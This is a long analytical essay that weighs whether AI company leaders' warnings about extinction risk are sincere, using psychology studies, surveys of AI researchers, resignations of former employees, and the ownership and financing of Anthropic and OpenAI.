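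Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He said he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how quickly AI would advance. In an essay that August, he asked why he had not taken the danger seriously sooner, and suggested that self-interest had made it easier to ignore, because researchers want to feel good about their work. He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI.

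When Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, however, he distinguished guilty regret, over something a person knew was wrong, from regret over a choice they would make again in the same circumstances but that might turn out badly. He said he felt only the second kind. His 2023 remarks had been unusually frank, but people who read them as a confession of guilt misunderstood him.

The theory that AI leaders feel guilty is a guess, because their public statements can't show what they privately feel. A leader who felt guilty, one who had calmly decided that the risk was worth taking, and one who was pretending could all publish the same essay. Hinton's regret doesn't show what Altman or Amodei feels either.

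Leaders' private actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements, though these actions often suggest mixed motives. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) describes an Axios report of 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for a public revolt after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. They were also hurrying to educate members of Congress, hoping to shape the rules that would follow. OpenAI replied that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable. People who thought the danger was just marketing would have little reason to prepare for it, but these executives were preparing to protect their companies as well as the public.

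### "Somebody else would have"

The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, argued that the obvious remedy for leaders who really feared a catastrophe was to shut their companies down. He imagined a fertiliser company that discovers its product could give millions of people cancer, warns the public and keeps producing it by the truckload. The analogy is weaker if other factories would sell the same fertiliser to the same farmers, because closing one would then save few lives. AI leaders say they are in this situation.

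Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as one in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. The only way out of a prisoner's dilemma is to change the payoffs, for example with fines. But a leader who truly expects a race to end in extinction is in a different situation, because winning would be worthless. That leader would slow down if sure that the others were slowing too, so reliable inspection might be enough. Karpf's demand for penalties therefore makes most sense if profit drives the companies, while Amodei's evaluators could do more good if the companies are driven by fear of extinction.

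The belief that someone worse would build it needs more support when it is used to justify founding a company. The founder must also think that the new company will be more careful than its rivals, that its care will make a difference, and that one more competitor will not speed everyone up. In a made-up example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company stays out, 6 per cent if it joins and takes the lead, and 12 per cent if it joins but doesn't lead, because of the extra competition. Joining then reduces the danger only if the company has more than a one-in-three chance of leading. A founder who puts that chance at one half expects joining to lower the risk to 9 per cent, while an outsider who puts it at one in five expects joining to raise the risk to 10.8 per cent.

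Self-interest gives founders a reason to be optimistic about the most important number here. A project can also continue after the reason for starting it has gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Hitler would get the weapon first, and he left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Most of his colleagues stayed, some out of curiosity and others because they hoped to end the war with Japan.

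A similar test for AI companies would be whether they slow down when the rivals they fear fall behind. Amodei partly accepts this test in his plan, under which American companies could slow down for as long as their lead over Chinese companies allowed.

### The psychology of mixed motives

Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for the way people's wishes influence what they honestly conclude. Ziva Kunda argued in a 1990 review that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they need reasons that seem sound, but that they search harder for reasons to believe what suits them.

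Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues demonstrated the effect in 1995. They gave pairs of participants the same file on a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and paid them extra for correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. Despite this incentive, plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 more than defendants did. When participants read the file before learning which side they were on, the gap shrank to about $6,900, and far fewer pairs failed to settle.

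This research does not suggest that AI leaders have convinced themselves that the danger is greater than it is. Someone who owns part of an AI company would, if anything, prefer to believe that AI is safe, as Bengio thought researchers did. The convenient belief for these leaders is that the danger is real and that their own company is the right one to handle it. Quartz pointed to an odd mixture of this kind in Amodei's January 2026 essay, where he described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" while running one of the companies most likely to collect the money.

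Moral licensing is closer to the suspicion about guilt. The term describes people allowing themselves to behave worse after doing something good or being reminded of their virtues. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported in 2001 that students who had first had a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a job suited a man better. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked 46 people to write about themselves using kind, neutral or unkind words, then invited them to donate up to $10 to charity. Those who used kind words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for neutral words and $5.30 for unkind words. By analogy, a leader who has warned the world about AI might feel entitled to launch another model.

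The donation result did not hold up well. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to replicate the work of Sachdeva's group, once with more than 900 participants, and did not find the effect. In 2015 Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a modest average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, but published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. Later researchers who corrected for this publication bias estimated the effect at between zero and about 0.2.

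A more recent analysis of 111 experiments, by Amanda Rotella and colleagues, may explain some of the disagreement. They found a moral licensing effect of about 0.6 standard deviations when other people could see the good deed, and only about 0.14 when nobody could. If that is right, licensing has more to do with reputation than with conscience. A risk warning is a very public good deed, so licensing could apply to it. But the experiments involved small choices made minutes after the good deed, so they cannot show that writing an essay leads a chief executive to run a company less carefully for years.

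Disclosing a conflict of interest does not always reduce its effect. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins they could see only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who could study it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the conflict was secret and $24 if the guessers knew about it. The average guesses in the three groups were about $14, $17 and $18.

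Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by $4 more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up the difference. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, or raised their figures because they expected people to discount their advice. Think tanks face the same problem as companies. Brookings notes beneath Wheeler and Baer's article that it receives money from Google, Amazon and Meta, but readers have no good way to work out how much that should matter.

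The participants in the coin experiment were strangers with no reputations to lose. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure worked better when the people receiving advice could punish a biased adviser, which supports Karpf and Wheeler. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Hinton avoided such a conflict by leaving Google, but the founder of an AI company can hardly do so without giving up the company.

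### The companies' reply

Anthropic's answer to these critics is the "race to the top" that its founders hoped to start, which is meant to use companies' self-interest to improve safety. If customers, lawmakers and talented engineers prefer a safer company, a rival that cares only about money will still invest in safety. A company can also act before a law exists. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

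Some of the history suggests that rivals copy Anthropic's safety measures. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger precautions as its models gained more dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed with a comparable framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the British government had asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so the rivals may have been responding to officials as much as to Anthropic. Altman gave a clearer case of imitation when he promised to admit embedded evaluators on the same day that Amodei proposed them, though the promise will mean more if the evaluators get real access.

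Amodei no longer relies on example alone. In his September essay, he warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and asked governments to step in. He would have less need to ask for a law if the race to the top had worked as well as Anthropic's founders hoped. By 2 December, two Axios journalists had written that AI companies were admitting that "they don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes the passage and adds that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors.

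Measures that cost a company sales would provide better evidence, since rivals lose little by copying a published policy. The case for the race to the top would be much stronger if rivals also copied a delay or restriction that lost them customers, and internal records showed that they did so because of Anthropic. If Anthropic instead dropped such measures whenever a rival refused to follow, the evidence would favor Karpf's view.

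A company could also test directly for the bias he suspects by asking employees who own many shares and employees who own few to judge, separately, whether the same model was safe to release. If the two groups had similar expertise and the large shareholders were consistently more willing to release it, that would suggest money was influencing honest people's judgement, though people optimistic about AI might also have chosen to hold more shares.

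## The view that the warnings mean what they say

The simplest explanation of the risk warnings is that the people who issue them are frightened. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended this view in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on 15 October 2026. He rejected as "clearly false" the claims that companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, distract people from nearer harms or shut out competitors. He argued that experts with no ties to big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

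The journalist Garrison Lovely had reached a similar conclusion in late 2024. He reasoned that if fear of extinction served Big Tech, the heads of the largest technology companies should have been spreading it, but most dismissed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about machines as capable as people. Mark Zuckerberg had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely found only one current head of such a company, Elon Musk, who said explicitly that AI threatened human existence.

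This split is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against David Sacks's charge against Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer and would lose orders in a slowdown, and Meta was giving its models away. Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists predicts that companies that would gain from a rule will support it and those that would lose will not, so Sacks could have expected the same split.

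### What the leaders said before they had companies

Dario Amodei was discussing whether superintelligent AI might destroy humanity by 2013, when, according to Alexander, he did not work in the technology industry. On 27 October that year he discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an obscure non-profit that studied how to keep very intelligent machines from harming people, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. Nobody debated the institute's strategy in 2013 to sell software, although taking part in that debate is not the same as predicting a catastrophe.

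Amodei's remarks in 2017 are more revealing because they resemble his plan of September 2026. By then he worked at OpenAI, and he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety, in a team of two with the researcher Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. In a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

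Hedley's account is one person's memory of an office dispute. Still, Amodei was promoting coordination four years before Anthropic existed, so he can't have invented the idea to raise the price of Anthropic's shares. At OpenAI, it seems to have put him at odds with the colleagues who cared most about money.

Sam Altman also wrote about extinction before he had an AI company. In February 2015, three months before he emailed Musk about starting a laboratory, he opened a blog post by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Soon afterwards he published a second post asking governments to regulate it.

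Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. Lovely quotes him saying in 2023, shortly before the board briefly removed him, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay on the future of AI, he specified only one drawback, disruption to the job market. A month later Amodei published a long, hopeful essay, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely's explanation is that growing companies have to worry about investors, lawyers and regulators, and that talk of extinction had become inconvenient.

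The leaders said less about extinction when they had more to sell, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. But in 2026 both men warned more loudly while their companies were preparing to sell shares. AI was also improving much faster by then, so the timing of the warnings fits both the advertising theory and the view that they were sincere.

The record also fits a less flattering account, in which Altman stressed the danger while he needed idealistic donors and researchers and stopped once customers mattered more. Lovely accepted that some people may have exploited the fear, but guessed that Altman believed what he wrote in 2015.

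The early statements rule out the theory that Amodei and Altman made up the danger after they had something to sell. They don't show whether the two men still believe the warning or repeat it because it has become useful.

### People who gave up money

More recent evidence comes from some former employees who gave up money, which economists would call a costly signal. Leaving behind a fortune in shares would be a terrible deal for someone who was bluffing, but it may feel like a small sacrifice to someone who expects the company to help end the world.

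Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to Alexander, the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares former employees had already earned, but Kokotajlo did not know that when he refused, so his decision is still good evidence of what he believed. He started a non-profit to warn about AI and puts the chance that it kills everyone at about 80 per cent.

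Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, at age 27, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. The amount depends on his contract, since departing employees usually keep the shares they have earned and lose the rest.

In the thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but that he had heard these same colleagues express fear in private. If he is right, the leaders' public warnings are milder than their private ones, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are advertising. An employee of one of the leading companies had told Lovely much the same a few years earlier, after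 discussing the subject with colleagues in "very private settings".

Lovely's source was anonymous, and Coxon wanted to raise the alarm. But Coxon had just publicly accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives, and someone that angry would have had good reason to say so if the executives' fear had been an act.

Kokotajlo and Coxon showed that they took the danger seriously by giving up their jobs. Their resignations are weaker evidence about the sincerity of Altman and Amodei, who have kept their positions.

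### What researchers say when asked for a number

Alexander relies most on a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power at 10 per cent or more. Seventy-two per cent thought safety research deserved a higher priority.

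A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in the same year and appeared to find the opposite. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024 from people who had recently posted AI papers online. When asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3 per cent named existential risk. In another question, 87 per cent said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 per cent said that the risks were greater.

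Both results can be true of the same person. A researcher might think AI is almost certain to flood the internet with false information and has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. She would answer 10 per cent if AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, but if UCL asked what worried her most, she might well mention false information because it is already happening. If every researcher answered this way, AI Impacts would report that all of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and UCL would report that nobody named it.

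The UCL result therefore doesn't show that researchers dismiss the danger, although one member of the team, Karanam, came close to saying so. Karanam answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam also did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and the categories were narrow. Even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 per cent of answers. Keeping AI under control or in line with human values accounted for 4 per cent, and humans losing power for 1 per cent. Together with the 3.4 per cent for existential risk, these make up at most 8.4 per cent, since an answer could count in up to three categories.

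However, the answers to the open question cast doubt on how firmly researchers hold the probabilities they give. A 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is worse than a flood of false information by almost any measure, and a researcher who was sure of that figure would probably mention it first. Many of those who gave AI Impacts a high number may have worked it out on the spot and rarely thought about it otherwise.

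The answers also vary with the wording. In a larger survey in 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned people different versions of the extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the plainest version, about the chance of "future AI advances causing" extinction or similar, had a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Another version, which asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, had a median of 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. Describing a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

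Grace and her colleagues wrote in the 2023 paper, as quoted by IFLScience, that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a chance above 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Alexander does not specify which wording produced "over half" in 2024. Researchers may have become more worried, or he may have chosen the wording with the highest answers.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability are even more sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this problem among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about machines that could do every job, they gave the same odds for 2116.

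A high probability of "catastrophe" may not refer to extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But the survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so a severe cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone. People also disagree about which disasters to attribute to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey of experts and skilled forecasters, those who attributed less of the risk to AI did so because they saw other causes of catastrophe as separate from it.

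| Survey | Respondents | What they had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 saw this version | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar | Over half gave at least 10% |
| UCL, June–July 2024 | 3,718 researchers who answered this question | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
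| *Prioritization of Risks*, late 2025 | 272 experts | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 of them |

The AI Impacts and UCL results are quite compatible, although their headlines differ. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, according to VentureBeat, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost 58 per cent considered an extremely bad outcome a "nontrivial possibility". O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate study of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. The typical AI researcher seems to be an optimist who thinks there is a small but serious chance of disaster.

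### Who answers and who pays

Several researchers invited to take the 2023 survey objected to it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. Some questions were based on the assumption that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it. He complained that AI Impacts had asked about extinction without describing how it would happen.

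Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received funding from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and regards AI as a threat to human survival. In *FAQ*, Grace replied that funding for such work was easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone. AI Impacts spent much of the money on paying respondents, so that people with no strong interest in the subject would answer too. Her reply addresses the suspicion that funders bought a result, but they may still have influenced which questions AI Impacts asked, because an organisation worried about extinction is more likely to pay for a survey about it.

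People who fear AI may also have been more likely to respond. About 15 per cent of the 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or a similar outcome, so committed worriers can't have produced that figure.

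None of this shows what the 85 per cent who did not answer think. If half of the people who answered would give at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but only a quarter of the rest would, the share among all researchers would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 25, or about 29 per cent. That would be well short of Alexander's "over half", but still an alarming number of experts.

The UCL survey is more vulnerable to the same problem. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, offered them no payment and got usable answers from about 4 per cent. They also had their own views on the subject and criticise AI safety research for putting speculative dangers ahead of immediate ones. Both teams asked the kind of question that suited their interests, and readers can learn more from the two surveys together than from either alone.

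Volunteers' answers can differ greatly from those of a broad sample. At a public event at Harvard University, audience members answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that their median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times that of the AI researchers. Many in the audience had presumably come because they were already worried.

The same caution applies to a newer survey of AI researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This would support Alexander much more strongly if the researchers were a random sample than if they were volunteers. Researchers can also want a slowdown because of lost jobs or cyberattacks without expecting human extinction. But if the result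 holds for the whole field, many people who want slower progress have no stake in protecting a frontier AI company's lead.

### Whether company ties make a difference

The two rival surveys agree on the point that matters most to Alexander's argument, that university researchers share the concern about existential risk found in industry. In 2023 Grace found that researchers in both groups gave a median estimate of at least 5 per cent for the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome. Karanam reported that about the same share of each group named existential risk as their main worry. If companies had invented the fear for profit, it should be more common among people whose employers profit from it.

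However, "industry" in these surveys covers every kind of company, and most people in it do not work for OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the highest estimates do come from people who have worked at frontier AI companies. According to the notes in Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent after Coxon resigned. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Both chose to speak during a week of alarm, so they may not be typical even of their own companies.

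Insiders might be more frightened because they see more capable models before the public does. But many of them joined these companies to work on safety because they were already frightened. To test which explanation matters more, researchers would have to ask the same people to estimate the risk before they were hired and again a few years later.

The experts on Alexander's list are less independent than he suggests. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in 2023. Christiano, who put the odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50%, had been half of Amodei's safety team, so his view is hardly independent of Amodei's. He left OpenAI in 2021, however, and no longer had an employer's product to promote in September 2026, when he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers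 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

### Whether a plot would make sense

A company that says publicly that its product could kill everyone gives officials a reason to restrict that product, which is one way a plot could be as foolish as Alexander thinks. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to them. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, which had closed shortly before, experts typically gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a new model on safety grounds by 2028. A company plotting regulatory capture would want rules that hurt its rivals, but this order applied to Anthropic's own models.

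A deliberate deception would also have to involve or fool very many people. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July were not all repeating their employers' lines. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Many signatories presumably own shares in their companies, so they have a financial interest too, but it would be hard to keep a thousand people quiet about a plot, especially when some of them later resign and criticise the company.

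The industry does not agree on what the public should believe. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were spreading the story that fear of AI is a "psyop" (psychological manipulation), possibly on behalf of Big Tech. He accepted that well-funded groups were also working hard to publicise the risks, and that they too deserved scepticism.

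Companies often pursue strategies that fail, so the foolishness of a plan is only weak evidence that nobody tried it. Executives could have wrongly expected warnings to bring in customers or favorable rules. The argument also applies only to deliberate deception. The investor Gavin Baker and the political scientist Dave Karpf accept that Amodei is sincere, so they could agree with everything in Alexander's essay and keep their objections.

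### Belief within one circle

Many of the people who warn about extinction have known one another for years. Altman thanked Amodei for reading drafts of his 2015 posts on machine intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who took part in the 2013 discussion with Amodei, later co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI Impacts. Alexander worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. These ties don't make them dishonest, but friends who read the same essays can make the same mistake.

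If *n* people make estimates and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, then by a standard statistical formula their average is only as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a hundred people and a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, the result is about 3.3, and asking a thousand people from the same circle would hardly improve it. If AI safety researchers' errors were this correlated, Karpf's complaint that they have talked one another into extreme conclusions would be serious even if they were all honest and clever.

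But a shared social circle cannot easily explain why researchers who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent. It better explains estimates such as 50 or 80 per cent, which are common among people who know one another and rare in the broad surveys. An outsider could reasonably take the danger seriously because of the surveys while giving the highest estimates much less weight.

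People in the circle may also agree too readily about what to do. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published two weeks after Alexander's essay on corporate plots, opposes the idea that careful companies should stop on their own and raise the alarm. Alexander prefers a global pause. If that is impossible, he wants safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as possible, pause together for as long as their lead lasts, and use the time to make their most advanced AI safe before releasing it.

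Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has admired Alexander since his teens, was dismayed. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he compared the fallback plan to openly nationalist calls for America to win the AI race. He wrote that the fallback plan's tone was much gentler, but that both proposed that good people build a dangerous technology quickly so that bad people would not get it first. He thought AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area had gone from seeking the agreement of a large part of humanity to relying on a small group of allies.

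Buterin's summary leaves out the pause that Alexander wanted the leading companies to take. But Buterin identified a reason proof of sincerity may not reassure the public. People who truly fear careless rivals have a motive to race them.

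## Who gains the wealth, and whether safety policy adds to it

After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, each of its seven co-founders held stock worth about $20 billion. People who think risk warnings serve to concentrate wealth can point to that figure, and to much larger ones for Amazon and Google. But those figures don't show whether the warnings contributed, because a company can make a few people very rich without help from safety policy.

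### Who owns Anthropic and OpenAI

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each, a total of about $81 billion and the largest share sale on record. Two days later it announced that the banks running the sale had bought 147 million more. Seven companies that supply chips or cloud computing, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had also bought $26 billion of stock privately, which brought the total to about $119.5 billion.

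Estimates of Anthropic's value that week ranged from $1.1 trillion to $1.75 trillion, partly because the share price moved and partly because people counted different shares. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, used the offer price, while the Associated Press used the first day's close to reach roughly $1.75 trillion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, used the next day's price of about $85 to reach $1.1 trillion. That figure matches the roughly 13.3 billion shares that existed at the time, while the higher ones seem to include shares that employees and Amazon could still claim.

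Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took the figures for the two largest stakes from the final prospectus. The table values Anthropic's shares at $83 and OpenAI's at their price in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised.

| Owner | Share of the company | Value | Say over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Amazon | 14.6% | $161 billion | None |
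| Anthropic: Google | 13.4% | $147 billion | None |
| Anthropic: seven co-founders | About 12.5% | $138 billion | Elect a minority of directors |
| OpenAI: Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion | None |
| OpenAI: OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | Appoints every director |
| OpenAI: employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | None |

Amazon and Google had invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, on which they had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion. They also profit by selling it computing power. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all.

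Neither company can vote its shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders would largely run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees together could overrule the trust.

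OpenAI took its present form on 28 October 2025, when its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all the company's owners now hold ordinary stock that rises in value with the business. This ended the 2019 cap on returns, which had limited the first investors to 100 times what they put in.

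As a simplified example of the change, suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with all returns capped at 100 times the investment, so they could together receive up to $1 trillion before the non-profit got anything. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules but would get $130 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules but would get $1.3 trillion from the stake. The cap favoured the public only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, which was the case OpenAI had created it for.

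The Foundation can recover some of the difference, because it will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That increase from the 2025 price would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion or more. By November 2026, investors had reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

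### Safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, directly accuses the AI industry of concentrating wealth. Its *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that the industry uses the prospect of machines as capable as people to push aside ordinary questions about who benefits from AI. In this account, a company that may be about to cure every disease, or to end the world, can present its demand for money, electricity and political favour as a necessity, and hopeful promises help it do so as much as risk warnings do.

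Some of the best evidence for the charge that safety warnings serve to concentrate wealth comes from OpenAI. In January 2016, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous group might use published research to build something unsafe. He wrote that everyone should benefit from the results, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the details of how it had built the model, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

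Sutskever's email suggests that the safety argument for secrecy was sincere, since he made it privately and years before OpenAI had a product to protect. But even a sincere argument can lead to concentration, because limiting the science to careful people requires someone to decide who is careful, and here the people deciding were the ones who would keep the science.

Gavin Baker's objection that a few humans should not control intelligence is mainly about power, which can be concentrated even when wealth is not. If Anthropic's founders gave away all their ordinary shares, they would keep 50.1 per cent of the votes, because those votes come from the special share, which carries no claim on the company's money. Founder control is also common in technology companies that don't warn about extinction, and Anthropic lets a trust with no stake in its profits choose most of its directors. A founder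 who feared that shareholders would demand reckless speed would have reason to want control. Baker could accept all this and still object that the public has no vote.

Dario Amodei accepted part of the critics' charge, that AI could concentrate wealth, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that John D. Rockefeller's fortune had equalled about 2 per cent of American output, and that Elon Musk's already exceeded that share before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. He thought AI could produce personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars. He also worried that it could weaken democracy, which depends partly on the rich and powerful needing everyone else's labour. If machines did the work, ordinary people would lose that leverage.

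Amodei's essay treats the concentration of wealth as a danger of AI itself and does not consider whether his safety proposals could add to it. Karpf thinks they would, because he sees every proposal in Amodei's plan for pacing as benefiting Anthropic. Olson found that factions in the Trump administration and business executives had a similar fear, that new regulatory hurdles would give frontier AI companies too much power.

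### Computing power, market advantage and safety policy

The cost of computing power alone explains much of the concentration. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of computing power by early November. Anthropic's proceeds from the record share sale and the private purchases came to $117.6 billion, about 13 per cent of that sum. The commitments run over many years, and the company expects to pay for most of them from revenue. A newcomer has no such revenue and would need backers with hundreds of billions of dollars, and few exist besides the companies that already own much of the industry.

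AI Now's own analysis supports this explanation because it describes a dependence on large technology companies that did not come from safety rules. In 2023 its directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, wrote with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, that almost every AI start-up relied on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing power and a route to customers.

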